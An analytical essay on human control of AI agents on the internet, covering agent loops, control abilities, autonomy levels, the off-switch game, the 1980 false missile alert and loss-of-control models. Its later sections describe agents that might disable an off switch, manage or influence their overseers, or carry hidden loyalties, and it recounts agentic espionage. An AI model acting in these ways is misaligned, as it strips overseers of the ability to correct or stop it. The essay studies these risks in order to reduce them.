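# Keeping human control over AI agents on the internet: the case for it and how it can work at scale

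## What it means to control an agent on the internet

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act over several steps toward a goal, such as by running code, sending messages or making payments. People use agents to browse, shop, write software and deal with other agents, often without watching each step. Human control over agents is people's practical ability to keep that work within bounds they have chosen. One widely held view is that control must stay in human hands if people are to avoid catastrophes. *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet* (2025), in Communications of the ACM, attributes this view to Ece Kamar of Microsoft's AI Frontiers Lab.

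### How an agent works

An agent is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines the person's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text, the prompt. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model may also write a plan and revise it along the way. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single request may lead to hundreds of calls.

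The model acts on the outside world only by emitting text that requests an action, which ordinary software then performs. Every cycle therefore contains a point at which a program or a person could refuse the request. How much control this provides depends on whether every tool passes through that point. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits what a command can read and change. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from elsewhere fall outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

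The prompt also grows with each cycle, but a model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when a conversation gets too long. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that condensing a history can lose subtle safety constraints, which is a good reason not to keep an important limit only in the prompt.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it produces text, which often does its harm when a person acts on it. An agent can do harm directly, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents. The person using a chatbot therefore serves as a check on the model, though nobody planned it that way. An agent acts without that person, so anyone who wants such a check has to build it.

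### The agentic internet

The agentic internet is an internet on which many such agents act for people and deal with websites, services and one another. Some definitions are broader than others. Communications of the ACM describes it, at its most basic, as a series of autonomous agents that make at least one decision on a user's behalf, which would include a program that chooses when to pay an electricity bill. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Web*, use a narrower definition, in which agents persistently plan and coordinate tasks, use websites and services that are accessible to them, and interact continuously with one another. They give the example of booking a flight. On the older web, a traveller visits several sites, adjusts filters, compares tickets and books. On the agentic web, the traveller gives a destination, a weekend and a budget, and the agent does the rest, possibly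 with help from other agents. People remain the end users, and agents become what the paper calls "mid users", which do the navigating. Wibowo and Polyzos say that "Agentic Web", "Agentic Internet" and "Internet of Agents" are names for the same thing.

The agentic internet exists only in part. In 2025, *Communications of the ACM* described society as "on the cusp" of a fully functioning one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison and Boulos, 2026) argues that it is technically feasible, but that terms of service, outdated laws and platforms that block or degrade agents' access, often in secret, obstruct it. According to the paper, platforms make little distinction between a malicious bot and an agent with a user's express authority. Agents do little to help platforms tell the difference, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index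 do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI.

Control over agents depends heavily on whether they work in a closed group or on an open network. Wibowo and Polyzos describe closed groups as running under a unified control plane, one set of software that directs all the agents. A firm running such a group can in principle log and halt every agent in it. On an open network, where agents from many developers interact, no single party can do this, and each operator can stop only its own side of a transaction.

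### Developer, operator, user and third party

The developer trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and authority, and should be able to change or end its work. The user makes the particular request. Someone with a personal shopping agent is both operator and user, but when an employee makes a request to a company's agent, the company is the operator and the employee is the user. An affected third party is someone who did not give the agent a task but is affected by what it does, such as a seller who receives a mistaken order.

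*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, adds a system deployer, who connects the model to tools and gives users an interface. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval before any action, the user could have declined to give the agent purchasing authority, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent to the sale. Each can therefore blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

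The word "user" is harder to define when agents call on other agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request as the user, whether human or AI, so a chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. Authority then passes along a delegation chain, a series of handovers from a person to an agent and on to further agents. Software can be a user in this sense, but the operator is always a person or an organisation.

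### What control consists of

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on losing control of AI for never settling what control is. It defines control broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could be in control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI system. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control more narrowly, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways.

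The narrower definition suits agents better, because an operator needs to know whether this agent will stop when told to. But it leaves out the mechanism, which Chin and colleagues describe. Control needs its own loop that senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes, and it can break if any of these functions fails. They also treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level. A finance director may keep a department's monthly spending steady while nobody in the department could say what a given agent bought this morning.

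Controlling an agent means being able in practice to see what it does, decide what it may do, and stop it in time. A formal right to do these things is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely a formality unless the person giving it has useful evidence, enough time to judge it, the authority to intervene, and a way to change the outcome.

In practice, control consists of five abilities. Limiting means fixing in advance what the agent can reach and do, for instance which accounts it can use and how much it can spend. Approving means deciding whether to allow a particular action before it happens. Watching means following the agent's actions closely enough to notice when something is wrong. Stopping means halting the agent and cancelling what it has begun where that is still possible. Tracing means finding the person or organisation responsible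 for what the agent did.

Other people's lists of controls, drawn up years apart, largely overlap. Shavit and colleagues recommended constraining an agent's actions, requiring approval, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, attributing it to someone and keeping it interruptible. The principles in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include least privilege (giving an agent only the access its present task needs), traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Agreement on the parts of control isn't evidence that any of them works. People who ask for human control also don't all want the same parts. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026), a comparison of communities forming around agents, found that "human control" meant constraining what an agent does in communities concerned with deployment, but legitimacy, identity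 and accountability in more social ones.

### Oversight and liability

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. They describe it, using a definition from the management literature, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and it finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. An auditor who reads last month's logs oversees the agents but can't control what they already did. An alarm that flags odd behaviour is also oversight under their definition, and it prevents harm only if somebody can then act on it.

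Other authors distinguish oversight from control differently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human overseer as someone whom an organisation has prepared and placed to monitor a running system and intervene. Manheim and Homewood would largely call this control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. The dispute is mostly about labels, and the important question in each case is whether the person can still change the outcome.

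Liability is the duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Manheim and Homewood class it as a remedial form of oversight. It differs from control. A firm may be liable for an agent that none of its staff could have stopped, and an engineer who can switch an agent off may owe nothing. Of the five abilities, tracing is closest to liability, and on a strict reading it is not control. It belongs with the other four because a third party who meets a misbehaving agent needs it to find the person who can withdraw the agent's authority. Tracing also gives operators who expect to answer for their agents a reason to use the other abilities.

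### In the loop, on the loop, and five levels of autonomy

With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before it takes certain actions. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An agent that pays only after a manager approves has a human in the loop. An agent that announces a payment and makes it ten minutes later unless the manager objects has a human on the loop, even if the manager's screen looks almost the same in both cases.

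Baum and Laux also consider a person to be on the loop if that person sets limits beforehand and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance. They suggest that this anticipatory kind of control may remain workable for agents that are too fast and too numerous to correct live, but they leave the full argument to later work.

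Neither arrangement guarantees that the person pays attention. Someone who approves every decision without exercising judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight. This is more likely with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests for permission.

Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale, with five levels of autonomy that they name after the role the user plays.

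| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct the whole task; the agent acts only on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Pause, comment and ask for changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Clear obstacles, supply passwords, sign off consequential actions |
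| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Their "operator" is narrower than the general term and means a user at the lowest level, who does most of the planning and deciding personally. A firm whose agents run at level 5 is still their operator in the general sense, because it gave them their task and authority, even though its staff only observe.

The main claim behind the scale is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with one research agent at all five levels, keeping the model, tools and request the same. A developer can run a capable agent at level 2, or a weak one at level 5 on a simple, well-scoped task. The scale describes what a design allows users to do, which may differ from what they do, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers at level 4 from rubber-stamping.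 Most real deployments also mix arrangements. A level 4 agent might have a human in the loop for payments but not for the forty web pages it reads beforehand.

### An example: 200 purchasing agents

Suppose a firm runs 200 purchasing agents, and each takes 30 actions an hour, such as opening a supplier's page, comparing two prices, writing to a seller or placing an order. Some of the actions are payments. Together the agents take 6,000 actions an hour, or 100 a minute. The firm is the operator, the employee who asks for forty desk chairs is the user, and the supplier is a third party. Most mistakes do little harm, since an agent that opens the wrong page can open another. Sending a payment goes through the same loop as comparing prices, but it is an irreversible action, which means that nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or effort.

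The firm sets a spending cap and a list of permitted suppliers before the agent orders chairs, and a manager approves the payment before it leaves the account. While the agent works, a supervisor watches its log and can stop it if it starts ordering too many chairs. If the wrong goods arrive anyway, the firm's records let the supplier or an auditor trace the order to the employee who requested it and the manager who approved it.

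## The argument that a human must keep control

Kamar's claim appears in a passage about kill switches. Communications of the ACM first quotes Faisal Hoque, an entrepreneur and author, who says that a kill switch is possible for a particular application but not for all AI, since that would mean the entire network. The reporter then paraphrases Kamar as saying that with a kill switch, a human keeps actual control of the agent, and that this must continue if people are to avoid catastrophes. Kamar's quoted words are milder. She speaks of research into reducing the risks of agents and into human-agent collaboration that "puts people in control". The article gives no argument for the stronger claim, but one can be rebuilt from four premises.

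1. Agents will sometimes take wrong actions.
2. Testing cannot find every such failure beforehand.
3. Some wrong actions are catastrophic if nobody interrupts them.
4. No other safeguard is yet reliable enough to replace a person who can interrupt.

It follows that wherever an agent could cause a catastrophe, some person must be able to interrupt it. Other agents, such as one that can only compare the prices of chairs, are exempt.

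Few people dispute that agents make mistakes. Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert at the University of Michigan, says in the same article that nobody has solved hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact) or value alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people want). She adds that errors may snowball when agents interact, and that systems that are acceptable individually may be risky together.

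Testing can miss rare mistakes that can still happen often when agents act at scale. If the 200 purchasing agents described earlier make a serious mistake once in every 100,000 actions on average, a test of 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of revealing none. In use, at 6,000 actions an hour, the agents would make such a mistake about every 17 hours. A longer test would be more likely to catch one, but testers would still have to guess which websites, sellers and other agents the purchasing agents will encounter, and these keep changing on an open network.

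The next section examines the premise that some uninterrupted mistakes could be catastrophic, by looking at how an agent's action could lead to very large harm. Of the four premises, the one about other safeguards is the most open to challenge, because it depends on how they compare with people today, and that could change. The premise is that training, technical limits and automated reviewers are not yet good enough to do without people, which can be true even if people are not good at interrupting agents. If a program came to catch more dangerous actions than people do, the argument would no longer support keeping a person in that role.

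### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer case for human control. It ranks systems in five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it picks a function and its inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. The paper lists the system alone as being in control only at the fifth level. At the fourth, people still determine which functions exist.

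They collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the promised benefits and feared harms under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. They then considered how greater autonomy affects each value. Risks to safety, security and privacy grow, while efficiency and assistance to the user bring both more benefit and more risk. They draw the line at agents that write and run their own code because such agents can open security breaches that no developer foresaw. Below that level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders.

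The paper lists reasons but does not count incidents at each level of autonomy, so it can't show how steeply the risk rises. Its conclusion that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit also fits poorly with its finding that assistance, efficiency and relevance can all improve with autonomy. The paper also makes a more defensible claim, that agents under partial human control offer most of those benefits at lower risk.

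Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Codex routinely writes and runs code, but inside a sandbox. It would count as fully autonomous under the description of the top level of autonomy alone, but not under the definition, as long as the sandbox holds. The proposal is therefore best read as a case against removing the sandbox, and it offers little argument against agents that write code inside one.

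Mitchell and colleagues also report opposing arguments that fully autonomous systems could help researchers understand human intelligence and could offset human error and irrationality. Others hold that artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a person, would be fully autonomous if anyone built it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over that too, which restates their position. The point about human error needs a fuller answer, because a person who can interrupt an agent is useful only if they notice its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite an example of people noticing such mistakes from the history of nuclear weapons.

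### The false alarm of June 1980

In their account, computers in 1980 falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading toward North America, bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by cross-checking the warning systems. The outline is correct, but the footnote cites a news story about a scare in November 1979. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* shows that this was a separate event. The 1979 scare, apparently caused by routine testing of a computer system, went far enough that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was woken.

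Two official accounts describe the false missile alert of 3 June 1980: a Senate committee report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), and a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980). At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which commanded the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. Staff telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed data from warning satellites and radars and had no indication of any launch. Within two minutes of the first false display, the duty controller had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A few minutes later the display showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed 200 missiles, and later 220, all supposedly landed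 already. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent them messages to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile.

According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the supposed launches followed no logical pattern, and the numbers differed between posts. The U.S. Department of Defense memorandum adds that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

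The episode does support a human check, under favourable conditions. The officers had some minutes to think and evidence that didn't come through the faulty equipment. They also had practice, since the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors between January 1979 and June 1980. A supervisor who sees only an agent's own summary of its work has no such independent evidence. What happened next also gives a little support to the premise about other safeguards. After 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error. When the error returned on 6 June, the changed software did not immediately identify it and crews started their engines again, but NORAD's staff immediately judged the displays to be false.

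Mitchell and colleagues draw a lesson from the episode about the risks of ceding control to autonomous systems, but it is weaker evidence for that lesson because nobody had ceded control. Hart and Goldwater stress that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning, and they deny that the United States came close to nuclear war. A machine with authority to launch might have acted on the false numbers, but one that required the sensors to agree would have rejected them for the same reason the officers did. Strategic Air Command afterwards gave its duty officer a similar rule, which under most conditions required comparing the sensors' data with NORAD's before alerting the crews.

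The people involved did not respond perfectly either. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level threat assessment conference to end the incident, but doing so triggered a standard procedure, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether any checklist could cover every scenario and whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

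### The off-switch game

Unlike the missile warning system, an agent with a goal may have a stake in whether people believe it, since it can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The game has a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, which has some value U for her. It can switch itself off, which has value 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure of U. The human knows U, though she can't write down her preferences in full.

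If the human is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0) in every case, and on average it is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Without the human, the robot can only choose the better of acting and not acting on average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either E[U] or 0, and so

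E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting for the human's decision is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad. That decision gives the robot information, and when getting information has no drawback, it can't make a well-reasoned choice worse on average.

Suppose a purchasing agent is considering an order worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. The good outcomes add 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the average, and the bad ones subtract 0.1 × 200 = 20. If the human catches only a share c of the bad orders and never blocks a good one, waiting for the human is worth 9 − 20(1 − c).

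| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts alone | 9 − 20 = −11 |
| Does not act | 0 |
| Waits for a human who catches every bad action | +9 |
| Waits for a human who catches 80% of them | 9 − 4 = +5 |
| Waits for a human who catches 50% of them | 9 − 10 = −1 |

Waiting is better than not acting only when c exceeds 0.55. Below that, the operator would do better not to place the order than to let an agent propose it to a reviewer who misses so many bad actions. How many bad actions real reviewers catch has to be measured, as the section on approving actions discusses.

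Reviewers also block good actions by mistake. A reviewer who blocks a fifth of them reduces the 9 to 7.2, and must then catch more than 64% of the bad ones to be worth consulting. For a safer action, with a one in a thousand chance of the bad outcome, acting alone is worth +9.79 and a perfect reviewer raises that to +9.99. The gain of 0.2 disappears if asking takes time and attention worth more than that, or if the reviewer wrongly blocks more than about 2% of the good actions. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves out the time and attention that asking takes, although *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers how such a burden affects the best strategy. This reasoning therefore favours asking a person about dangerous actions but not about routine ones.

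Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do allow for human error. Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model a person who errs more often when less is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait, called Δ, is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

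Here π′ measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action responds to its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a stronger incentive to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human has better judgement. A robot that is certain of U has a reason to wait only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

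Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue against making agents very uncertain about what people want, because such agents are of little use, and the loss grows as they have more options. They also point out that in their game the human is the only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

The robot in the game is an idealisation that computes expected values for the human's benefit. An agent built on a language model does not choose its tool calls this way, so the theorem can't predict whether it will stop when told to. The operator can still use the arithmetic to decide which actions need a person's consent, whatever the agent's motives.

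### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

Kamar reportedly claims that people will not avoid catastrophes without human control of AI agents. Whether that is true depends on what counts as control. Limiting an agent in advance is one of the five abilities that make up control. If setting limits is enough, almost any safe deployment involves human control, and the claim is nearly true by definition. The claim is stronger if it means that a person must be able to interrupt a running agent.

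Understood that way, it has exceptions. An agent with read-only access to a catalogue of office furniture doesn't need a person standing by, because it can't do serious harm with that access. Baum and Laux's emergency brake, which people control only through its settings, is another exception. Operators can also decline to run an agent. In the worked example, not placing the order avoids the loss of 200 without a reviewer, but a good reviewer lets the operator avoid the loss and still collect the 9.

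Avoiding catastrophe therefore requires live human control only when operators want the benefits of an agent with dangerous powers and no other safeguard catches enough of its dangerous actions. This claim is narrower than the reported one and easier to defend. It also makes clear that operators can remove a dangerous power when a person can't control its use, an option that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to obscure.

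Control is not sufficient either. A person who can stop an agent may still fail to do so in time, as the inattentive reviewer does with 45% or more of the bad actions. Controlling each agent may also not give people control over what the agents do together. Suppose that a hundred firms each supervise one purchasing agent, and a false rumour of a shortage leads every agent to order early. Each supervisor sees only one sensible order. None of them can see the shortage that the orders cause together, or cancel the other ninety-nine orders.

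### When the person in control intends harm

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the person in control wants to prevent harm. The most direct objection to human control is that some people want to cause harm, and an obedient agent makes them more capable of causing it.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and says the group succeeded in a small number of cases. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent. People chose the targets, and the agent returned to them at various points for review and further direction. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people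 stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

These operators had control by the usual tests, because they set the task, reviewed progress and made the important decisions. If a bank's own security team had used the same arrangement, it might have passed for good practice. Here, a few human decisions were enough to direct a large amount of harmful work. The figures come from Anthropic's investigation of misuse of its own product, and the estimate of four to six decisions is rough, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

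*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes the objection to its extreme. A coup now needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. The paper argues that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them, that someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities such as advanced weapons development. In the first case, the coup is possible because the AI always obeys the person in charge. The scenario is a forecast about systems more capable than the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and cyber offence, not a description of what purchasing agents can do.

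The objection shows that human control is not sufficient, but it does not show that an agent without human control would be safer. The spies' agent would still have been dangerous if they had stopped supervising it. The argument therefore has to specify which people hold control, and over what. In the espionage case, Anthropic intervened from outside the operation, banning accounts as it identified them over ten days and notifying affected organisations. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that also divide control. They say that AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

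Dividing control over an agent adds risk, because each party that can stop the agent could do so wrongly. A developer able to cut off spies, for example, can also cut off a hospital. An agent that refuses harmful orders also takes some control away from its operator. The demand for human control therefore sometimes conflicts with the demand for agents that refuse crimes, and an off switch held by one person cannot satisfy both.

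### Whether an aligned agent would need control

An aligned agent reliably pursues what the people it serves want. If developers could build one, human control might seem needlessly burdensome or even harmful, because a person who overruled the agent would usually be making a mistake.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) state this objection most precisely in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They change the off-switch game so that the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. Even when both want the same outcome and the human is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy is sometimes for the agent to act without asking.

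In their example, an agent helps a person delete files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent has code that suits one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it has a value of 0.

| Computer | Older code | Newer code |
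|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is then +1. If the agent instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to +1.75. This is because older code does little damage on version 2.0 and works on version 1.0, where the person would have blocked it because they can't see which code it is.

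This limits the original theorem, but in the example the agent can solve the problem by saying which code it has. The person then runs older code on version 1.0 and newer code on version 2.0, refuses the other two combinations, and gets an average of +2, which is better than either strategy above. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. They also warn that partial measures may backfire, since giving the human more information, or opening a limited channel between the two, can mean that the best strategy involves less deference. A person who sees "Run this script?" is in the same position as the person who can't see the code, so for agents on the internet, the quality of the request matters at least as much as whether the agent makes one.

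A more basic difficulty with relying on alignment is that someone has to establish it. Even if an aligned agent needs no control, we can only conclude that a particular agent needs none if we have a test that tells aligned agents from others, and Hickok's remark that value alignment has no solution applies to today's agents. Even a perfect grasp of someone's preferences would not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with such a grasp could still lack some fact the person has and choose a course the person knows to be disastrous. For example, a purchasing agent may understand a firm's wishes completely and not know that the supplier's owner was arrested an hour ago.

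In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) adds that good aims alone do not make an agent respect an override. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that human correction would improve matters, the override is only a risk to that goal. An agent that cares about human welfare has no reason to destroy people, but it may have a reason to manage the few who hold the override, for example by influencing them or making itself indispensable to them. Suppose ten people oversee a system that serves ten million. If welfare is the sum of what everyone has, and the harm stays with those ten, even ruining their lives would subtract only about a millionth of the total.

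Clark's argument does not apply to an agent that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes or, under the conditions about human judgement in the off-switch literature, to one that is truly uncertain of its objective. Clark grants that people dispute how common settled goals are in practice, and that an incentive of unknown size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. Still, Clark identifies a gap in the objection. "Aligned" has to mean both that the agent wants good outcomes and that it leaves people able to correct it, and people still control an agent that meets the second condition.

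### Speed and competition

The remaining practical objection is that attackers do not wait for approval, so defenders who do will lose. At its peak, the agent in the espionage campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. At two per second, it would make 600 in the five minutes a security analyst might need to read an alert and reach a decision. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made the attack possible are also crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case.

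The reply is that a person need not approve every step. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command sent crews to their aircraft on ambiguous data because it might have lost the bombers by waiting, and because starting an engine is easy to reverse. Sending the bombers to attack required many further steps, all in the hands of senior civilian and military leaders. Similarly, a security agent could disconnect a suspicious computer at once and let a person decide whether to erase it. This works as long as the fast step is easy to undo. Disconnecting an office laptop usually is, but disconnecting a hospital's patient records may cause harm that reconnecting them can't undo. When waiting and acting wrongly could both cause irreversible harm, the reply fails, and the operator has to rely on limits set beforehand.

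Competition is harder to answer. A firm that pays people to review its agents' actions has higher costs and slower service than a rival that doesn't, and if customers can't see the difference in safety, the rival gains. On the earlier figures, an unsupervised agent loses 11 on the average order, which its owner should soon notice if it bears the whole loss. But others may bear part of it. Suppose the firm bears 20 of the 200 and strangers bear the other 180. An unsupervised order is then worth an average of 9 − 2 = +7 to the firm, while it still costs everyone together 11. A perfect reviewer would raise the firm's figure only to +9, so the firm will pay for one only if a review costs less than 2. For everyone together, a reviewed order is worth having at any review cost below 9.

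When the reviewer's cost falls between those two figures, a firm that follows its own interest will drop the reviewer, which puts more scrupulous firms at a disadvantage. Firms therefore can't be expected to provide enough control voluntarily when other people bear the losses, and a firm's choice to drop the reviewer doesn't show that the agent is safe without control. If the law made the firm liable for the full 200, its calculation would match everyone else's, provided that the injured strangers could find out whose agent it was.

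## How losing control could lead to catastrophe

Most wrong actions by agents are not catastrophic, even if nobody stops them. An agent that orders forty extra chairs does limited harm even if nobody notices the mistake for a year. The harm can become very large only if it grows faster than people can react, or if people lose the ability to react.

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale that people cannot repair within a reasonable time, such as mass deaths, the collapse of an economy or a lasting loss of self-government. There is no agreed threshold, but a mistake that bankrupts one firm is far too small to count. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of power from which humanity never recovers.

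### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or very costly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of definition with an older one from safety engineering. In STAMP, a model of accidents, a safe system stays within certain bounds, called safety constraints, and a controller acts to keep it there. If the system leaves those bounds, the controller has lost control, even if it regains control a minute later.

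STAMP has a method of analysis called STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which consists of a controller, the mechanisms that carry out its commands, the process it controls, and the sensors that report back. Finally, they look for commands that would be unsafe and ask how each could come about.

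In the firm with 200 purchasing agents, the supervisor is the controller, the stop button carries out the commands, and the log is the sensor. Control fails if the log leaves out payments, if the supervisor wrongly believes that the agents are only comparing prices, or if the stop command reaches 150 agents and misses 50. As Barrett and colleagues stress, it can also fail when every part works. If each agent stays within a spending cap of $5,000, the 200 agents together can still spend $1 million in one day.

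Barrett and colleagues develop the method only for a simple case with one controller, and leave systems with several agents or no single controller to later work. An open network of agents is such a system, so the analysis is only a starting point for it. Their review of other writers also yields two useful distinctions. Loss of control is active when the AI system's behaviour undermines human control, and passive when people stop exercising control. It is decisive when it happens quickly and openly, and accumulative when it builds up over years.

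Control can also weaken without disappearing. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a running score for human control over military agents. The score is the lowest of six measures, such as how far a correction changes an agent's behaviour and how recently the operator received an update on its state. Only an invented scenario supports the numbers, but taking the lowest measure makes sense because a perfect log doesn't make up for a stop button that does nothing.

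### Harm that outruns detection

Software can repeat a mistake quickly. An agent takes a harmful action and carries on with the next one. At some point a sign of trouble appears, such as a complaint or an odd total in the accounts. Somebody has to notice it, work out what it means, decide to intervene and halt the agent, and the harm keeps growing until they have done all of that. A simple formula gives its size:

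harm = actions per hour × share of actions that are harmful × harm per action × hours until stopped

Suppose the purchasing agents, which together take 6,000 actions an hour, misread a new price list. One action in a thousand is now a bad order that costs the firm $500. The firm loses 6,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $3,000 an hour.

| Time until somebody stops the agents | Bad orders | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
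| 10 minutes | 1 | $500 |
| 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning | 360 | $180,000 |

Both rows have the same agents and the same fault, so the delay alone makes the harm 360 times larger. Having someone check the accounts on a Saturday is usually easier than making the agents 360 times more accurate, which would reduce the harm by the same amount.

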